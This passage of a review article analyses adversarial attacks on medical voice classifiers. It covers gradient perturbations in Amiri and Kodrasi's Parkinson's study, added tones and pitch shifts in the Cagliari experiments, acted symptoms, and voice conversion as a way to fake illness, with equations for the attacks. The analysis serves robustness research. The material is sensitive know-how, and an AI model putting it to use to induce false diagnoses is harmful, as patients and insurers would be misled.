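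|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 67.2% | 1.8% | 96.4% |
| Food court | 65.2% | 2.0% | 96.0% |
| Kitchen | 67.4% | 3.4% | 93.2% |
| Living room | 70.6% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| City | 70.0% | 1.4% | 97.2% |
| KG (street) | 67.2% | 0.8% | 98.4% |

The attack was least effective in kitchen noise, where accuracy was 3.4%. At that accuracy, at most 6.8% of healthy speakers could have been labeled correctly, so at least 93.2% must have received a false diagnosis. The published accuracies are averages over five training runs, and the bound also holds for averages.

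The classifier mislabelled some of these speakers even before the attack. Its accuracy in kitchen noise was then 67.4%, so it must have labelled at least 34.8% of the healthy speakers correctly, even if it labelled every patient correctly. At most 6.8% of the healthy speakers kept the correct label after the attack, so the attack succeeded on at least 1 − 6.8/34.8, or 80%, of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The same calculation gives minimums between 87% and 99% for the other five kinds of noise.

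The same bound implies that the classifier labeled at least 93.2% of patients healthy. The perturbation therefore changed the labels of healthy speakers and patients in opposite directions, rather than making the classifier label everyone diseased.

There were only 50 healthy speakers, however. If 47 of them receive a false diagnosis, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 98%. Even 84% is a very high rate for this classifier on this kind of recording.

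### Why training on noise did not help

Amiri and Kodrasi added background noise at 15 decibels, so its amplitude was nearly 180 times the perturbation's. The retrained CNN still labelled about two thirds of speakers correctly with kitchen noise added, but almost none with the perturbation.

This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that random noise pushes a classifier's score up about as often as down, so training on noise rarely exposes the classifier to the combination of changes an attacker would choose. In their tests on handwritten digits, a network misread 89.4% of attacked images after normal training, and 86.2% or 90.4% after training with one of two kinds of random noise. *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations* likewise found that training neural networks on random noise did little to protect them against calculated perturbations.

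Adversarial training uses the attack itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training example, the program looks for the most damaging perturbation within the limit, then adjusts the parameters so that the classifier still gives the correct label. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, training with a one-step version of this method cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

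Amiri and Kodrasi tried adversarial training on the CNN with perturbations at the 60-decibel limit, but lacked the computing power to do the same for the wav2vec2-based classifier. The retrained CNN was less accurate on unaltered speech. It was more accurate overall under new attacks than before retraining, but its accuracy was still very low. They suggest three possible reasons: wrong labels in the data, a network that is too small, and too little data. They report the results only in a chart, so the text doesn't provide the figures needed to calculate a useful bound on false positives.

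The network's small size is a plausible reason. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting attacks takes a much larger network than classifying ordinary images. After adversarial training, their smallest networks gave every image the same label. A medical classifier that failed this way could label everyone diseased, which would make it useless, although no attack could make it worse. Amiri and Kodrasi's CNN has about 64,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes they give. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained successfully on handwritten digits, which are much simpler inputs, had over a million.

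The amount of data may matter as well. Each training round used about 80 speakers. Cutting their speech into segments gives thousands of examples but doesn't add voices. Adversarial training has had more success with other sounds. Lu and colleagues report that it protected their audio classifiers without reducing accuracy on unaltered clips. In a 2026 conference paper, *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues attacked classifiers of environmental sounds, spoken commands and musical instruments. They used gradients to find how much to amplify or weaken each frequency band, rather than adding a signal. Adversarial training helped on all three datasets, but attacks remained most successful on the smallest, which had 1,200 training clips.

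No one has retrained the Parkinson's CNN with more speakers or more layers to find out which explanation is right. The CNN's failure does not show that adversarial training cannot work for voice classifiers in general.

### Why the perturbations were strongest at high frequencies

Amiri and Kodrasi also found that, for both classifiers, the perturbations had more energy at high frequencies than at low ones, where speech has most of its energy. They suggest that the classifiers had learned irrelevant features from the high frequencies.

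That may be true, but there is a simpler possible explanation for the CNN. Its input is the logarithm of the spectrogram, which exaggerates changes to weak sounds. Adding 0.001 to a component with an amplitude of 1 changes its natural logarithm by 0.001. Adding the same amount to a component with an amplitude of 0.01 changes it by 0.095, or 95 times as much. An attacker with a fixed limit on the perturbation can therefore change the CNN's input most where the speech is weakest, whatever the CNN has learned about disease.

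This cannot be the whole explanation, because the wav2vec2-based classifier takes the waveform directly and showed the same pattern. The classifiers may also have relied partly on background noise. *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* (2024), by the same researchers, deals with databases in which noise differs between patients' and healthy speakers' recordings. One could test these ideas by removing the high frequencies, retraining both classifiers and attacking them again. If the attack worked just as well at low frequencies, that would mean it had used the high ones only because they were easiest to exploit.

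### What the experiment leaves untested

The most important limitation is that Amiri and Kodrasi had full access to the classifiers. An attacker without it might train a separate classifier, calculate the perturbation for that one and hope that it also works on the real target. Evidence from other fields suggests that this is much less reliable. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) calculated hidden perturbations that turned the output of four noise-removal programs into gibberish, but a perturbation made for one program did not work when simply applied to another. In Mądry and colleagues' image experiments, seven-step attacks left their hardened classifier with an accuracy of 50.0% when the attacks used its own gradients, and 64.2% when they used those of a separately trained copy.

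Amiri and Kodrasi had two classifiers for the same disease and the same speakers, but they do not report testing either one on perturbations made for the other. This test would have taken little extra work and given a first indication of whether the attack could work on a classifier that the attacker has never seen.

An attacker without gradients could also submit many versions of a recording and learn from the outputs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024) tested attacks on classifiers that identify a speaker's emotion. White-box attacks reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to between 6.3% and 6.8% on three datasets, and a black-box attack did better than one of the white-box attacks. Emotion classifiers are fairly similar to voice classifiers for depression or Parkinson's disease, so keeping a medical classifier's parameters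 secret may not be enough to protect it. But the success of a black-box attack depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

Another limitation is that Amiri and Kodrasi added the perturbation directly to the digital input, rather than playing the altered speech through a loudspeaker and recording it again. A room would add echoes and noise, and the loudspeaker and microphone would weaken some frequencies. Schwarzer and colleagues' attack succeeded in simulations of this situation, but only when they included the room's acoustics in calculating the perturbation. They also found that adding random noise after the attack gave moderate protection. Amiri and Kodrasi's noise experiment on the Parkinson's CNN does not test this, because they calculated the perturbations for recordings that already contained the noise.

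Amiri and Kodrasi do not say whether they perturbed each recording as a whole or each of the CNN's overlapping half-second segments separately. If they perturbed the segments separately, the same moment of speech could have been changed in two different ways. No single sound file could contain both changes, so an attacker who had to submit one file might do less well than the table suggests.

With more steps, however, the attack might have fooled the Parkinson's classifiers at an even stricter limit than 60 decibels. Ten steps from a single starting point is a fairly weak attack. In *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (2024), attacks on programs that recognise artificial speech succeeded most often after about 50 steps. Schwarzer and colleagues used between 5,000 and 20,000 steps, which took about an hour for each recording.

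All the recordings came from one collection, in one language, and concerned one disease. Both classifiers were only moderately accurate on unaltered recordings. A better classifier might place healthy speakers further from the threshold, although high accuracy did not protect the image classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked.

The lack of a listening test seems less serious. If someone plays the speech at 65 decibels, about the level of ordinary conversation, a perturbation 60 decibels weaker reaches only 5 decibels, well below the background noise of a normal room. Schwarzer and colleagues ran a listening test on perturbations they had hidden with a model of human hearing, and most participants could not reliably hear them. A formal test of the Parkinson's recordings would still be worthwhile, but few listeners would probably notice a perturbation 60 decibels below the speech.

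### Later studies

Follow-up work has so far added little. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025), which Kodrasi co-wrote, calls resistance to such attacks an important research direction but discusses only one experiment on the subject, the one from 2024. *Publications of Mahdi Amiri sorted by journal and type*, a list from Idiap, the Swiss institute where both researchers worked, includes a 2026 conference contribution on making vocal biomarkers withstand noise and echoes, but no second attack study.

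Others have used the same mathematics on medical sound for different purposes. Chang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis*, applied the fast gradient sign step repeatedly to respiratory sounds to help explain a classifier's decisions. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) uses perturbations to stop an eavesdropper's software from transcribing patients' speech while keeping the recordings useful for detecting dementia. Neither study measures how often healthy speakers receive a false diagnosis.

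The Cagliari group's attacks on voice disorder classifiers appear to be the only comparable published experiments. The most useful next step would be to repeat Amiri and Kodrasi's attack on a second collection of recordings, altering only the healthy speakers' recordings and calculating the perturbations on a different classifier from the one being tested.

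## Added tones, shifted pitch and acted symptoms

An attacker who knows nothing about a classifier's parameters can still make cruder changes, such as mixing in a hum or lowering the pitch. Perelli and colleagues tried both, along with two gradient attacks. Unlike Amiri and Kodrasi, they altered only healthy voices, to get them labelled "pathological". Their experiment is therefore the most direct published evidence on induced false positives, but it is unclear what the paper's main percentages measure.

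### The recordings and the classifiers

The Cagliari group used two collections of held vowels. HUPA, which a Madrid university recorded with a nearby hospital, has 100 recordings of healthy speakers and 100 of people with polyps, nodules and other vocal fold disorders. Each recording lasts one to three seconds. From the Saarbrücken Voice Database, a German collection with more than 2,000 speakers, the group took only recordings of "ah" at normal pitch, and limited the patients to those with cysts, polyps or paralysis of one vocal fold. This left 260 recordings of healthy speakers and 260 of patients.

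The classifiers took either mel-spectrograms or MFCCs as input. Each was a small CNN, MobileNetV3Small, or a version of one of these in which a support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary between two groups, makes the final decision. Two inputs and four designs make eight combinations, but the paper reports only six classifiers and does not identify the two missing combinations.

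The test set was 20% of each collection. If it was balanced, it had about 20 healthy recordings from HUPA and 52 from Saarbrücken, so each HUPA recording changes the HUPA result by five percentage points. If 8 of the 20 kept their healthy label, the rate would be 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 22% to 61%.

### Loud tones did the most damage

To add a tone, the attacker computes a sine wave and adds it to the recording, number by number:

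x′ₙ = xₙ + A · sin(2πfn/s)

Here f is the tone's frequency, A its amplitude and s the number of measurements per second. The group used five frequencies (50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 hertz) and five amplitudes (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9). With strong tones, the share of healthy samples that the classifiers labelled correctly fell from 70–90% to below 40%. Amplitude mattered much more than frequency, and classifiers that used MFCCs were more robust than those that used mel-spectrograms.

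How the program prepares its pictures may explain both patterns. Perelli and colleagues scaled the mel-spectrograms to run from 0 to 1. If the program scales each picture by its own brightest point, a tone with ten times the energy of the strongest part of the voice becomes 1, and the brightest part of the voice drops to 0.1. The whole voice fades, whatever the tone's frequency. MFCCs are calculated from the logarithm of the energy in each band, so a tone mainly changes the few bands it falls into. In a picture with 64 bands up to 12,500 hertz, all five tones would fall in roughly the lowest five bands. But the paper does not describe the scaling in enough detail to confirm this explanation.

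The paper calls the added tone "imperceptible" but elsewhere describes amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.9 as a significant auditory disturbance. The second description is much more accurate. If the amplitudes are fractions of the largest value a sound file can hold, and the voice has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.2 on the same scale, then the quietest tone is only 3 decibels below the voice and the loudest is 10 decibels above it, with ten times the voice's energy. By comparison, Amiri and Kodrasi's perturbations were 60 decibels below the speech.

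Even if the amplitudes are relative to the voice's strength, the quietest tone would be about 17 decibels below the voice, which is still easy to hear on good headphones. A phone's loudspeaker barely reproduces 50 hertz, so someone who checks the recording on a phone could miss the lowest tones.

The loudest tones may also have damaged the recordings through clipping, which any sufficiently loud sound can cause. A voice with peaks of 0.5 plus a tone of amplitude 0.9 can reach 1.4, and an ordinary sound file cuts off everything above 1, which adds harsh overtones at many higher frequencies. The paper doesn't report whether the group lowered the combined volume to prevent this.

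### Five semitones is a large shift

The group's other simple attack lowered the pitch by five steps, with twelve steps to the octave. Each step is a semitone, so the new pitch is

f′ = f · 2^(−5/12) ≈ 0.75 · f

Lowering the pitch by five semitones moves a woman's "ah" from 200 hertz to 150, and a man's from 120 to 90. The paper first describes this as a "substantial modification" of the pitch, but later explains that the group chose the value to modify the samples slightly. Five semitones is a perfect fourth, the first interval of "Here Comes the Bride". Anyone who knows the speaker would notice the change, although a stranger might just hear a deep voice.

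Lowering the pitch reduced the share of correct labels for every classifier, but by less than adding tones did. According to the methods section, all the experiments lowered the pitch by five steps, yet the results compare several step sizes. Apart from a step of −1, the size of the shift was barely related to the size of the reported drop.

If the classifiers were reacting to pitch itself, a bigger shift should generally do more harm. Similar harm at every shift size suggests that the processing is at least part of the cause. Software that lowers the pitch without slowing the recording has to take the sound apart and reassemble it, which can smear the regular cycles of a vowel, and a classifier might mistake the smearing for a rough or breathy voice. Simple methods also lower the resonances of the throat and mouth along with the pitch. The group could have checked by lowering recordings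 five steps and then raising them back. If the classifiers still reported disease at the original pitch, the software would be the cause.

### Gradient attacks on the same classifiers

Perelli and colleagues also ran the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, at limits of ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.1. Both attacks worked at the smaller limit, and they worked better against MobileNet than against the other CNNs.

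MobileNet is also a convolutional network, and in this experiment it received shorter snippets (200 milliseconds instead of one second) at a higher sampling rate, so the result does not show that small CNNs are safer. In Amiri and Kodrasi's study, the small CNN was the more fragile of the two classifiers.

At ε = 0.1, projected gradient descent pushed the scores to "pathological", as intended, but the fast gradient sign method pushed them to "normal". The paper presents both results as signs of vulnerability, but the second method, which takes only one step, failed to fake a disease at this setting. The larger perturbation probably made this attack worse because the single step was a hundred times as long as at the smaller limit, too long for the slopes calculated at the original recording to remain a good guide.

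Whether a listener would hear a perturbation of ε = 0.001 depends on what the group perturbed. The paper describes gradients with respect to the "input features", which suggests the mel-spectrogram or MFCCs, but it also shows altered waveforms. If the limit applies to the waveform, a voice with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.2 would be at least 46 decibels above the perturbation at the smaller limit. At the larger limit, the voice might be only 6 decibels above the perturbation, which would then be loud noise. If the limit applies to the features, the attacker still has to find a sound that produces the altered features, and there may not be one. The group reports no signal-to-noise ratios and no listening test.

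They also let the white-box attacker alter each snippet separately, although the snippets overlap and a single file cannot contain conflicting changes to the same moment. The overlap is greater than in Amiri and Kodrasi's study. Each moment in the middle of a recording belongs to five of the 200-millisecond snippets, or to ten of the one-second ones.

### What the percentages count

The paper reports its results as a "true positive rate", which normally means sensitivity. But every attacked sample came from a healthy speaker, so the figure only makes sense as specificity, with "positive" meaning "correctly labelled healthy". If the figure covers all healthy speakers, a fall to 40% means a false-positive rate of 60%.

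There is a second problem. The group attacked only healthy samples that the classifiers had labelled correctly, so the rate before the attack should be 100%. The paper gives 70% to 90%. At least three readings could explain this, and they imply different attack success rates:

| What the percentages might count | Attack success rate if the share falls below 40% |
|---|---|
| All healthy samples, before and after | Above 43% (from 70%) or above 56% (from 90%) |
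| All healthy samples before, only the attacked ones after | Above 60% |
| Snippets from recordings labelled correctly as a whole | Above 20% of recordings, possibly all |

The first row is 1 − after/before, assuming that no sample went from wrong to right. The second row is 100% minus the remaining share.

If the recordings are equally long, the snippet share below 40% in the third row means that more than 20% of the recordings flipped. A recording keeps its healthy label only if at least half of its snippets do, so if at least 80% of recordings had kept the label, at least 40% of all snippets would have kept it too. Every recording could have flipped, for example if 39% of the snippets in each were labelled healthy.

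The third reading has some support. The group's charts, which show classifier scores rising after the attacks, use snippets from correctly classified files, and such files can contain misclassified snippets. But the group says it computed accuracy for both snippets and whole files, and does not say which one the 70% to 90% refers to. The fall "below 40%" may also not apply to all six classifiers. The safest conclusion is that strong tones made at least some of the classifiers label a substantial share of healthy samples "pathological". Calculating a precise attack success rate would require the group's counts for each recording.

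### How much protection the vote gives

A majority vote gives less protection than it seems to, because the classifier already mislabels some snippets from many healthy speakers before any attack. The attacker needs "diseased" labels for at least 24 of the 46 short snippets in a two-second recording. If 9 of a healthy speaker's snippets are already mislabeled, the attacker needs only 15 more.

Overlap between snippets weakens the vote further. A click shorter than 40 milliseconds appears in about five neighbouring snippets, so the 46 votes are in effect closer to ten separate ones. If one click flips every snippet that contains it, five clicks spaced 200 milliseconds apart flip 25 of the 46 snippets and change the diagnosis.

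The one-second snippets are even worse. A click at the midpoint of a two-second recording falls into at least ten of its 11 snippets. Some recordings in HUPA are only one second long, so they yield a single snippet and there is no vote.

Voting across snippets protects well against scattered errors but hardly at all against a steady tone or a lower pitch, which affects the whole recording. Suppose an attack flips 40% of snippets, all of them correct beforehand. If each snippet flipped independently, the majority needed to change the result, at least 24 of 46, would flip in only about 6% of recordings. If the attack flipped 60% of snippets, about 89% of recordings would flip. But the snippets of a held vowel sound nearly alike, so they will tend to flip together. In the extreme case where a speaker's snippets flip all at once or not at all, flipping 40% of snippets would flip 40% of recordings.

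### An attack or a robustness test?

Some of these tones can get into a recording without an attacker. European mains electricity alternates at 50 hertz, and badly shielded equipment picks up a hum at that frequency and its multiples, including 100 and 150 hertz. A faulty cable could therefore add three of the five "attack" frequencies, though rarely at such strength.

*Towards Robust Assessment of Pathological Voices* (2025) reports how ordinary noise affected two models that rate disordered voices. Some of the noise, such as babble, had been used in training, and some, such as a crying baby, had not. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from −5 to 10 decibels. The Cagliari tones would be about as loud as this noise if their amplitudes are fractions of full scale. The model that also received measures of vocal irregularity lost less performance than the other when the noise was unfamiliar.

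The tone experiment differs from such a test mostly in its purpose and in altering only healthy voices. The paper describes a black-box attacker as someone who relies on the classifier's output to provoke an error, but the tones and pitch shifts were fixed in advance without using any output. An attacker who could see the labels would try all 25 combinations of frequency and amplitude on one recording and keep the quietest that worked. This might succeed far more often than any single tone, but the paper does not report its success rate. So the experiment probably exaggerates how subtle a simple attack can be, and may underestimate how often a patient attacker would succeed.

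I think the tone and pitch experiments are better described as robustness tests, but their results are just as worrying, because a classifier that reports a polyp because of a hum will make mistakes even in clinics where nobody tampers with the recordings. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* found only a few small studies on making pathological speech detection withstand environmental distortions, so other classifiers may have the same weakness.

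The group also did not add the tones to patients' recordings, which would have helped to interpret the result. If the patients' scores rose as well, the tones would be pushing every voice towards "pathological". If they fell, the tones would be disrupting the classification in both directions.

### Acting ill

A speaker who wants to be diagnosed with a disease may not need software, because he can try to sound hoarse, slow or flat while recording. He alters his voice rather than the recording, so this is not strictly an induced false positive, but the wrong label could have the same consequences.

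The only experiment that clearly put this to a classifier is small and old. In 2000, Matassini, Hegger and colleagues, in *Analysis of Vocal Disorders in a Feature Space*, recorded men saying the Italian word *aiuole* (flower beds), which contains all five main Italian vowels. They computed ten features for each recording, including jitter, shimmer and several measures of disorder from chaos theory, and located the centres of two groups: 17 healthy speakers and 12 patients with early cancer of the vocal folds. A new voice gets an index:

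H = 20 · log₁₀(distance from the healthy centre / distance from the sick centre)

A negative value means the voice is closer to the healthy group. Seventeen healthy people listened to the patients as often as they liked, then imitated them as closely as they could. Matassini and colleagues reported that the imitations sounded quite similar to the patients' voices, yet all 17 scored between −53 and −5. The researchers concluded that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for healthy people to simulate a real disease, because nobody can directly control the irregular vibration.

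That conclusion is strong for a test of 17 amateurs. With no successes in 17 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate reaches 18%. The best imitator scored −5, within the range of four patients who had had vocal fold surgery (−7 to 4), so a more cautious threshold might have flagged him. The patients all had the same kind of cancer, so the result may not apply to ordinary hoarseness.

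A trained speaker can do much better, at least on standard acoustic measures. Schiller, Remacle and Morsomme (2019), in *Imitating Dysphonic Voice*, recorded a speech-language pathologist with 26 years of experience with voice disorders. She first practised with an old recording of her own voice during severe laryngitis, then recorded the imitation while a second specialist gave her feedback.

| | Normal voice | Imitated disorder |
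|---|---|---|
| Acoustic Voice Quality Index | 2.53 | 6.89 |
| Jitter | 0.314% | 2.772% |
| Shimmer | 1.386% | 9.177% |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 25.26 dB | 10.84 dB |

The index combines several measures into a severity score from 0 to 10, and for French speakers values above 3.05 count as disordered. A program that applied this cut-off would have labelled her ill. Jitter rose almost ninefold, which is evidence against the idea that people cannot produce irregular vibration on purpose. Five other speech-language pathologists heard a moderate to severe disorder. Two of them rated the imitation natural, one rather natural and two rather unnatural. But she was one exceptional speaker, and Schiller and colleagues did not test a machine-learning classifier because they wanted material for listening experiments.

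Speaking slowly is easier than sounding hoarse, but it may not be enough to imitate dysarthria, the slurred or weak speech caused by poor muscle control, as in Parkinson's disease. *Towards Inclusive ASR* (2025) trained classifiers on the rhythm and melody of dysarthric speech in Spanish, Italian and Tamil, then tested them on altered recordings of healthy speakers. Changing the speed or tempo by computer hardly affected the share labelled dysarthric, whereas voice conversion raised it substantially. This does not rule out that a person could fool the classifiers by imitating a patient, because a person can also slur consonants and pause in odd places, while a computer that stretches a recording treats every sound alike.

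Depression might be easier to act, because some of its vocal signs are ordinary habits of speaking. For *Feigned Depression and Feigned Sleepiness* (2004), 22 healthy people described a cartoon, counted to ten and held an "ah", once normally, once as if depressed and once as if sleepy. Pretending to be depressed changed their speaking rate when they counted or spoke freely, but not their pitch range. Uy and colleagues found that depressed speech differs in both, with flatter pitch. The 2004 study, which used no classifier, also found no significant difference in speaking rate between feigned depression and feigned sleepiness.

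*Speech Model Reveals Depression and Remission* (2021) gives an indirect reason to think that acting could work. The researchers trained a model to distinguish happy from sad speech, then used it to look for depression in clinical interviews with Danish patients and healthy speakers. Researchers often hire actors to record the emotional speech used to train such models. If a depression classifier responds to the same cues as a sadness classifier, a healthy person could raise their score by acting sad convincingly. No published study appears to have tested this, or to have run acted hoarseness or slurring through a modern neural network.

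## Voice conversion and synthesis that imitate diseased speech

The specialist who convincingly imitated a hoarse voice had 26 years of experience with voice disorders, but software might let an untrained person do the same. Voice conversion changes how a recording sounds but keeps the words, so a converter trained on patients' recordings could in principle make a healthy speaker sound hoarse, slurred or breathless. Researchers have built such converters, mainly to help people with speech disorders, but have published very little on whether voice classifiers then report a disease. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on converting patients' voices to hide their identities. This work shows that conversion can change a classifier's output even when nobody is trying to imitate an illness, so a changed label is hard to interpret.

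### How a program rebuilds a voice

Many converters split a recording into separate descriptions, change some of them, and reassemble the sound:

y = V(D(c, s, p, r))

Here c is the content (the sequence of speech sounds), s describes the speaker's voice, p is the pitch over time, and r is the rhythm (how long each sound and pause lasts). A decoder D, usually a neural network, turns these four into a spectrogram, which the vocoder V turns into the new waveform y. To imitate a disease, an attacker would keep c and replace some of the others with values learned from patients. For example, they would replace p and r to produce flat, halting speech, or s to produce a rough voice.

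Zhu (2024), in *Development of Generalizable, Interpretable, and Privacy-Preserving Human-Centric Audio Applications*, a doctoral thesis from Quebec, describes a converter of this kind that works as follows:

1. A speech recognition program writes the recording down as a sequence of phonemes, the individual speech sounds, and marks the pauses.
2. Two networks trained to recognise speakers compute embeddings of 512 and 192 numbers, which the converter joins into one list of 704.
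3. The converter swaps this list for that of another, artificial voice.
4. FastSpeech 2, a network that normally reads text aloud, turns the phonemes and the new list into a spectrogram.
5. HiFi-GAN, a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound.

The difficult part is separating the content from the voice. If the content keeps traces of the healthy voice, the result will sound only partly converted. Representing the content as phonemes avoids this, because phonemes don't record whether a voice is hoarse or clear. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses a recording into a small code and whose decoder rebuilds the recording from that code. If the decoder also receives the speaker's embedding, the code doesn't need to contain the voice, and a sufficiently small code has room for little except the words. A code that is too large still carries some of the original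 voice, but making it too small leaves the words unclear.

A third design, CycleGAN, does without separate descriptions. It trains one network G to turn healthy speech into patients' speech and another network F to turn it back. Further networks, called discriminators, try to distinguish the converted recordings from real ones, and G and F improve until the discriminators fail. To stop G from producing just any patient-like sound, the training also penalises

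‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(z)) − z‖₁

where x is a healthy speaker's recording and z a patient's. The sum is small only if each recording survives the round trip, which it could not do if G had lost the words. *An Objective Evaluation Framework for Pathological Speech Synthesis* (2021) used CycleGAN to convert healthy speech into pathological speech of different levels of intelligibility. The method doesn't require the same person's speech before and after an illness, which researchers rarely have.

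But a discriminator will use any difference between the two groups of recordings. Suppose researchers recorded the patients in a clinic with a humming ventilator and the healthy speakers in a quiet office. G can then fool the discriminator partly by adding a hum. A voice classifier trained on the same recordings may have learned to associate the hum with disease, so the conversion could flip the classifier's label without making the speaker sound ill.

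### What changes for the attacker

Amiri and Kodrasi needed the classifier's parameters to calculate a perturbation, and they kept the change about 60 decibels below the speech. Voice conversion doesn't require access to the classifier, and the change doesn't have to be that quiet. It does require recordings of patients, preferably many different patients, and a recording of the person who is to sound ill. *An Objective Evaluation Framework for Pathological Speech Synthesis* points out that patients' recordings are scarce because collecting them is slow and subject to research ethics rules. Restricting access to these recordings might therefore protect against voice conversion, although keeping a classifier's parameters secret does not.

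Converted speech would also work more reliably outside the laboratory, because saving a recording or sending it over a phone line can destroy a faint perturbation but not slurred consonants. A good conversion could also deceive a doctor who plays the recording, which an inaudible perturbation cannot do. Programs that detect artificial speech may not help much, because those trained on healthy voices do poorly on synthetic patient speech, according to *HCFD* (2026).

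A converted voice might also fool several classifiers at once. Flattening the pitch should raise the score of any depression classifier that treats flat pitch as a symptom, while a perturbation often works against only one network. This assumes that the classifiers rely on symptoms, which is doubtful for many of them.

If voice conversion reproduces hoarseness perfectly, a classifier that reports hoarseness is right about the sound, unlike one fooled by an inaudible perturbation. The false claim is that the speaker's own throat produced the hoarseness. Retraining the classifier to ignore such recordings would make it miss real patients. More accurate measurement would not reveal a perfect imitation, just as it would not reveal that a blood sample had been swapped.

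An attacker who can see the classifier's output could do better still. Researchers already use automatic feedback for legitimate purposes. Idiap's *PaSS* project plans a closed-loop system in which software assesses the synthetic speech, the assessment guides the synthesis, and clinicians test the results. If an attacker replaced the assessment software with a voice classifier, the same loop would search for voices that the classifier labels diseased. The search might find convincing symptoms, but it might equally find odd noises that happen to trigger that classifier.

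### Precedents in speech recognition and medical imaging

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) tested style transfer as an attack on programs that transcribe speech. Success rates against those programs are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on medical classifiers. A transcript should stay the same whoever speaks and however they speak, so if the words are still clear and the transcript changes, the program has made a mistake, but a voice classifier for Parkinson's disease is supposed to respond to the manner of speaking.

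A closer parallel comes from medical imaging, where researchers have used generative networks to produce fake X-rays and photographs of the retina with signs of disease. These images misled both medical professionals and detection software. Nobody has shown that a voice converted from healthy to ill can deceive an expert.

A hospital usually takes its own X-rays, so an attacker has to break into its systems or intercept the file. Voice classifiers are attractive partly because patients can record themselves at home, which also lets a speaker who wants a false diagnosis send in a converted recording. But a doctor who doubts the recording can ask the patient to say "ah" again, whereas repeating an X-ray takes equipment and another dose of radiation.

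### Some symptoms are harder to copy than others

*An Objective Evaluation Framework for Pathological Speech Synthesis* criticises the usual way of judging synthetic speech, which is to average listeners' ratings of how good it sounds. A converter whose output is rated higher than real patients' speech has probably failed to reproduce the disorder, and it is unclear whether untrained listeners can judge disordered speech at all. The paper proposes testing synthetic speech with programs that detect and analyse pathological speech instead.

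By this standard, a synthetic voice succeeds if a detector reports the disorder. If the voice was made from a healthy speaker's recording, that result is also an induced false positive. People who build speech synthesis for clinical use and people who attack voice classifiers could therefore run nearly the same experiment, and both would have trouble interpreting the result, because the detector may be responding to something other than the disorder.

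Hoarseness seems difficult to reproduce. Bottalico, Nudelman and colleagues conclude that voice cloning copies healthy speech very well but still has difficulty reproducing dysphonia, a disorder that makes the voice rough, strained or breathy. Their paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?*, is a lay summary of a conference talk and may not have been peer reviewed. Voice cloning imitates a particular person from samples of their speech, so the programs had this difficulty even with a hoarse voice to copy.

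A likely reason is the way converters represent sound. In a voice at 200 hertz with a jitter of 1%, neighbouring vibrations of the vocal folds differ in length by only 0.05 milliseconds. If the converter computes its spectrogram from windows of 50 milliseconds, each window covers ten vibrations. The irregularity then only slightly blurs the spectrogram, and the vocoder has to infer the individual vibrations. A vocoder trained almost entirely on healthy speech will tend to produce regular ones.

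Dysarthria may be easier to imitate, because slow or slurred speech spans many windows. In *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) used TORGO, a collection that includes recordings of people with dysarthria, and report that cloning preserved the characteristics of their speech. They wanted to give researchers more training material without exposing patients' identities. But an attacker would have to add symptoms to healthy speech, which is harder than preserving symptoms already in a recording.

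The European Union's research database, CORDIS, lists a 2021 paper by Illa, Halpern and colleagues on adapting pathological voices with an autoencoder. The 2023 study of Dutch speakers with tongue tumours converted healthy speech into pathological speech and tried to preserve its severity. *Evaluating State of the Art Voice Conversion Models* (2025) instead made dysphonic voices sound healthier. Intelligibility, naturalness and perceived vocal health improved substantially, and preference scores for the three best converters were up to 200% higher than for the unprocessed voices.

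The last result and the difficulty of cloning hoarseness suggest that voice conversion may currently be better at hiding a voice disorder than at faking one. Most converters learn from healthy speech, so their output tends to sound healthy. An insurance applicant could probably hide a vocal fold disorder with existing software, but someone faking one to claim a disability benefit would need a specialised converter. Nobody appears to have compared hiding and faking a disorder on the same classifier.

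### Three converters and a proposal for faking illness

Zhu's thesis comes closest to connecting voice conversion with false diagnoses. A patient who sends a voice recording to a company's server also reveals who he is, so Zhu wanted to anonymise the recording by disguising the speaker while keeping the signs of COVID-19. The thesis builds on *On the Impact of Voice Anonymization on Speech Diagnostic Applications* (Zhu, Imoussaïne-Aïkous and colleagues, 2023), which studied how anonymisation affects COVID-19 detection.

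The thesis compares three converters:

| Converter | What it keeps | What it changes | Trained on COVID-19 recordings | Average time per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAdams | Words, rhythm, buzz of the vocal folds | Resonances of the throat and mouth | No | 0.97 seconds |
| Ling-GAN | Phonemes and pauses | Voice, pitch, loudness, length of sounds | No | 9.44 seconds |
| Ling-Pros-GAN | Phonemes, pauses, pitch, loudness, length of sounds | Voice | Yes | 23.62 seconds |

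The McAdams method needs no neural network. It splits each short stretch of speech into the buzz and the resonances that shape it, moves the resonances, and puts the two back together. If s is the number of measurements per second, a resonance at f hertz moves to

f′ = (s/2π) · (2πf/s)^α

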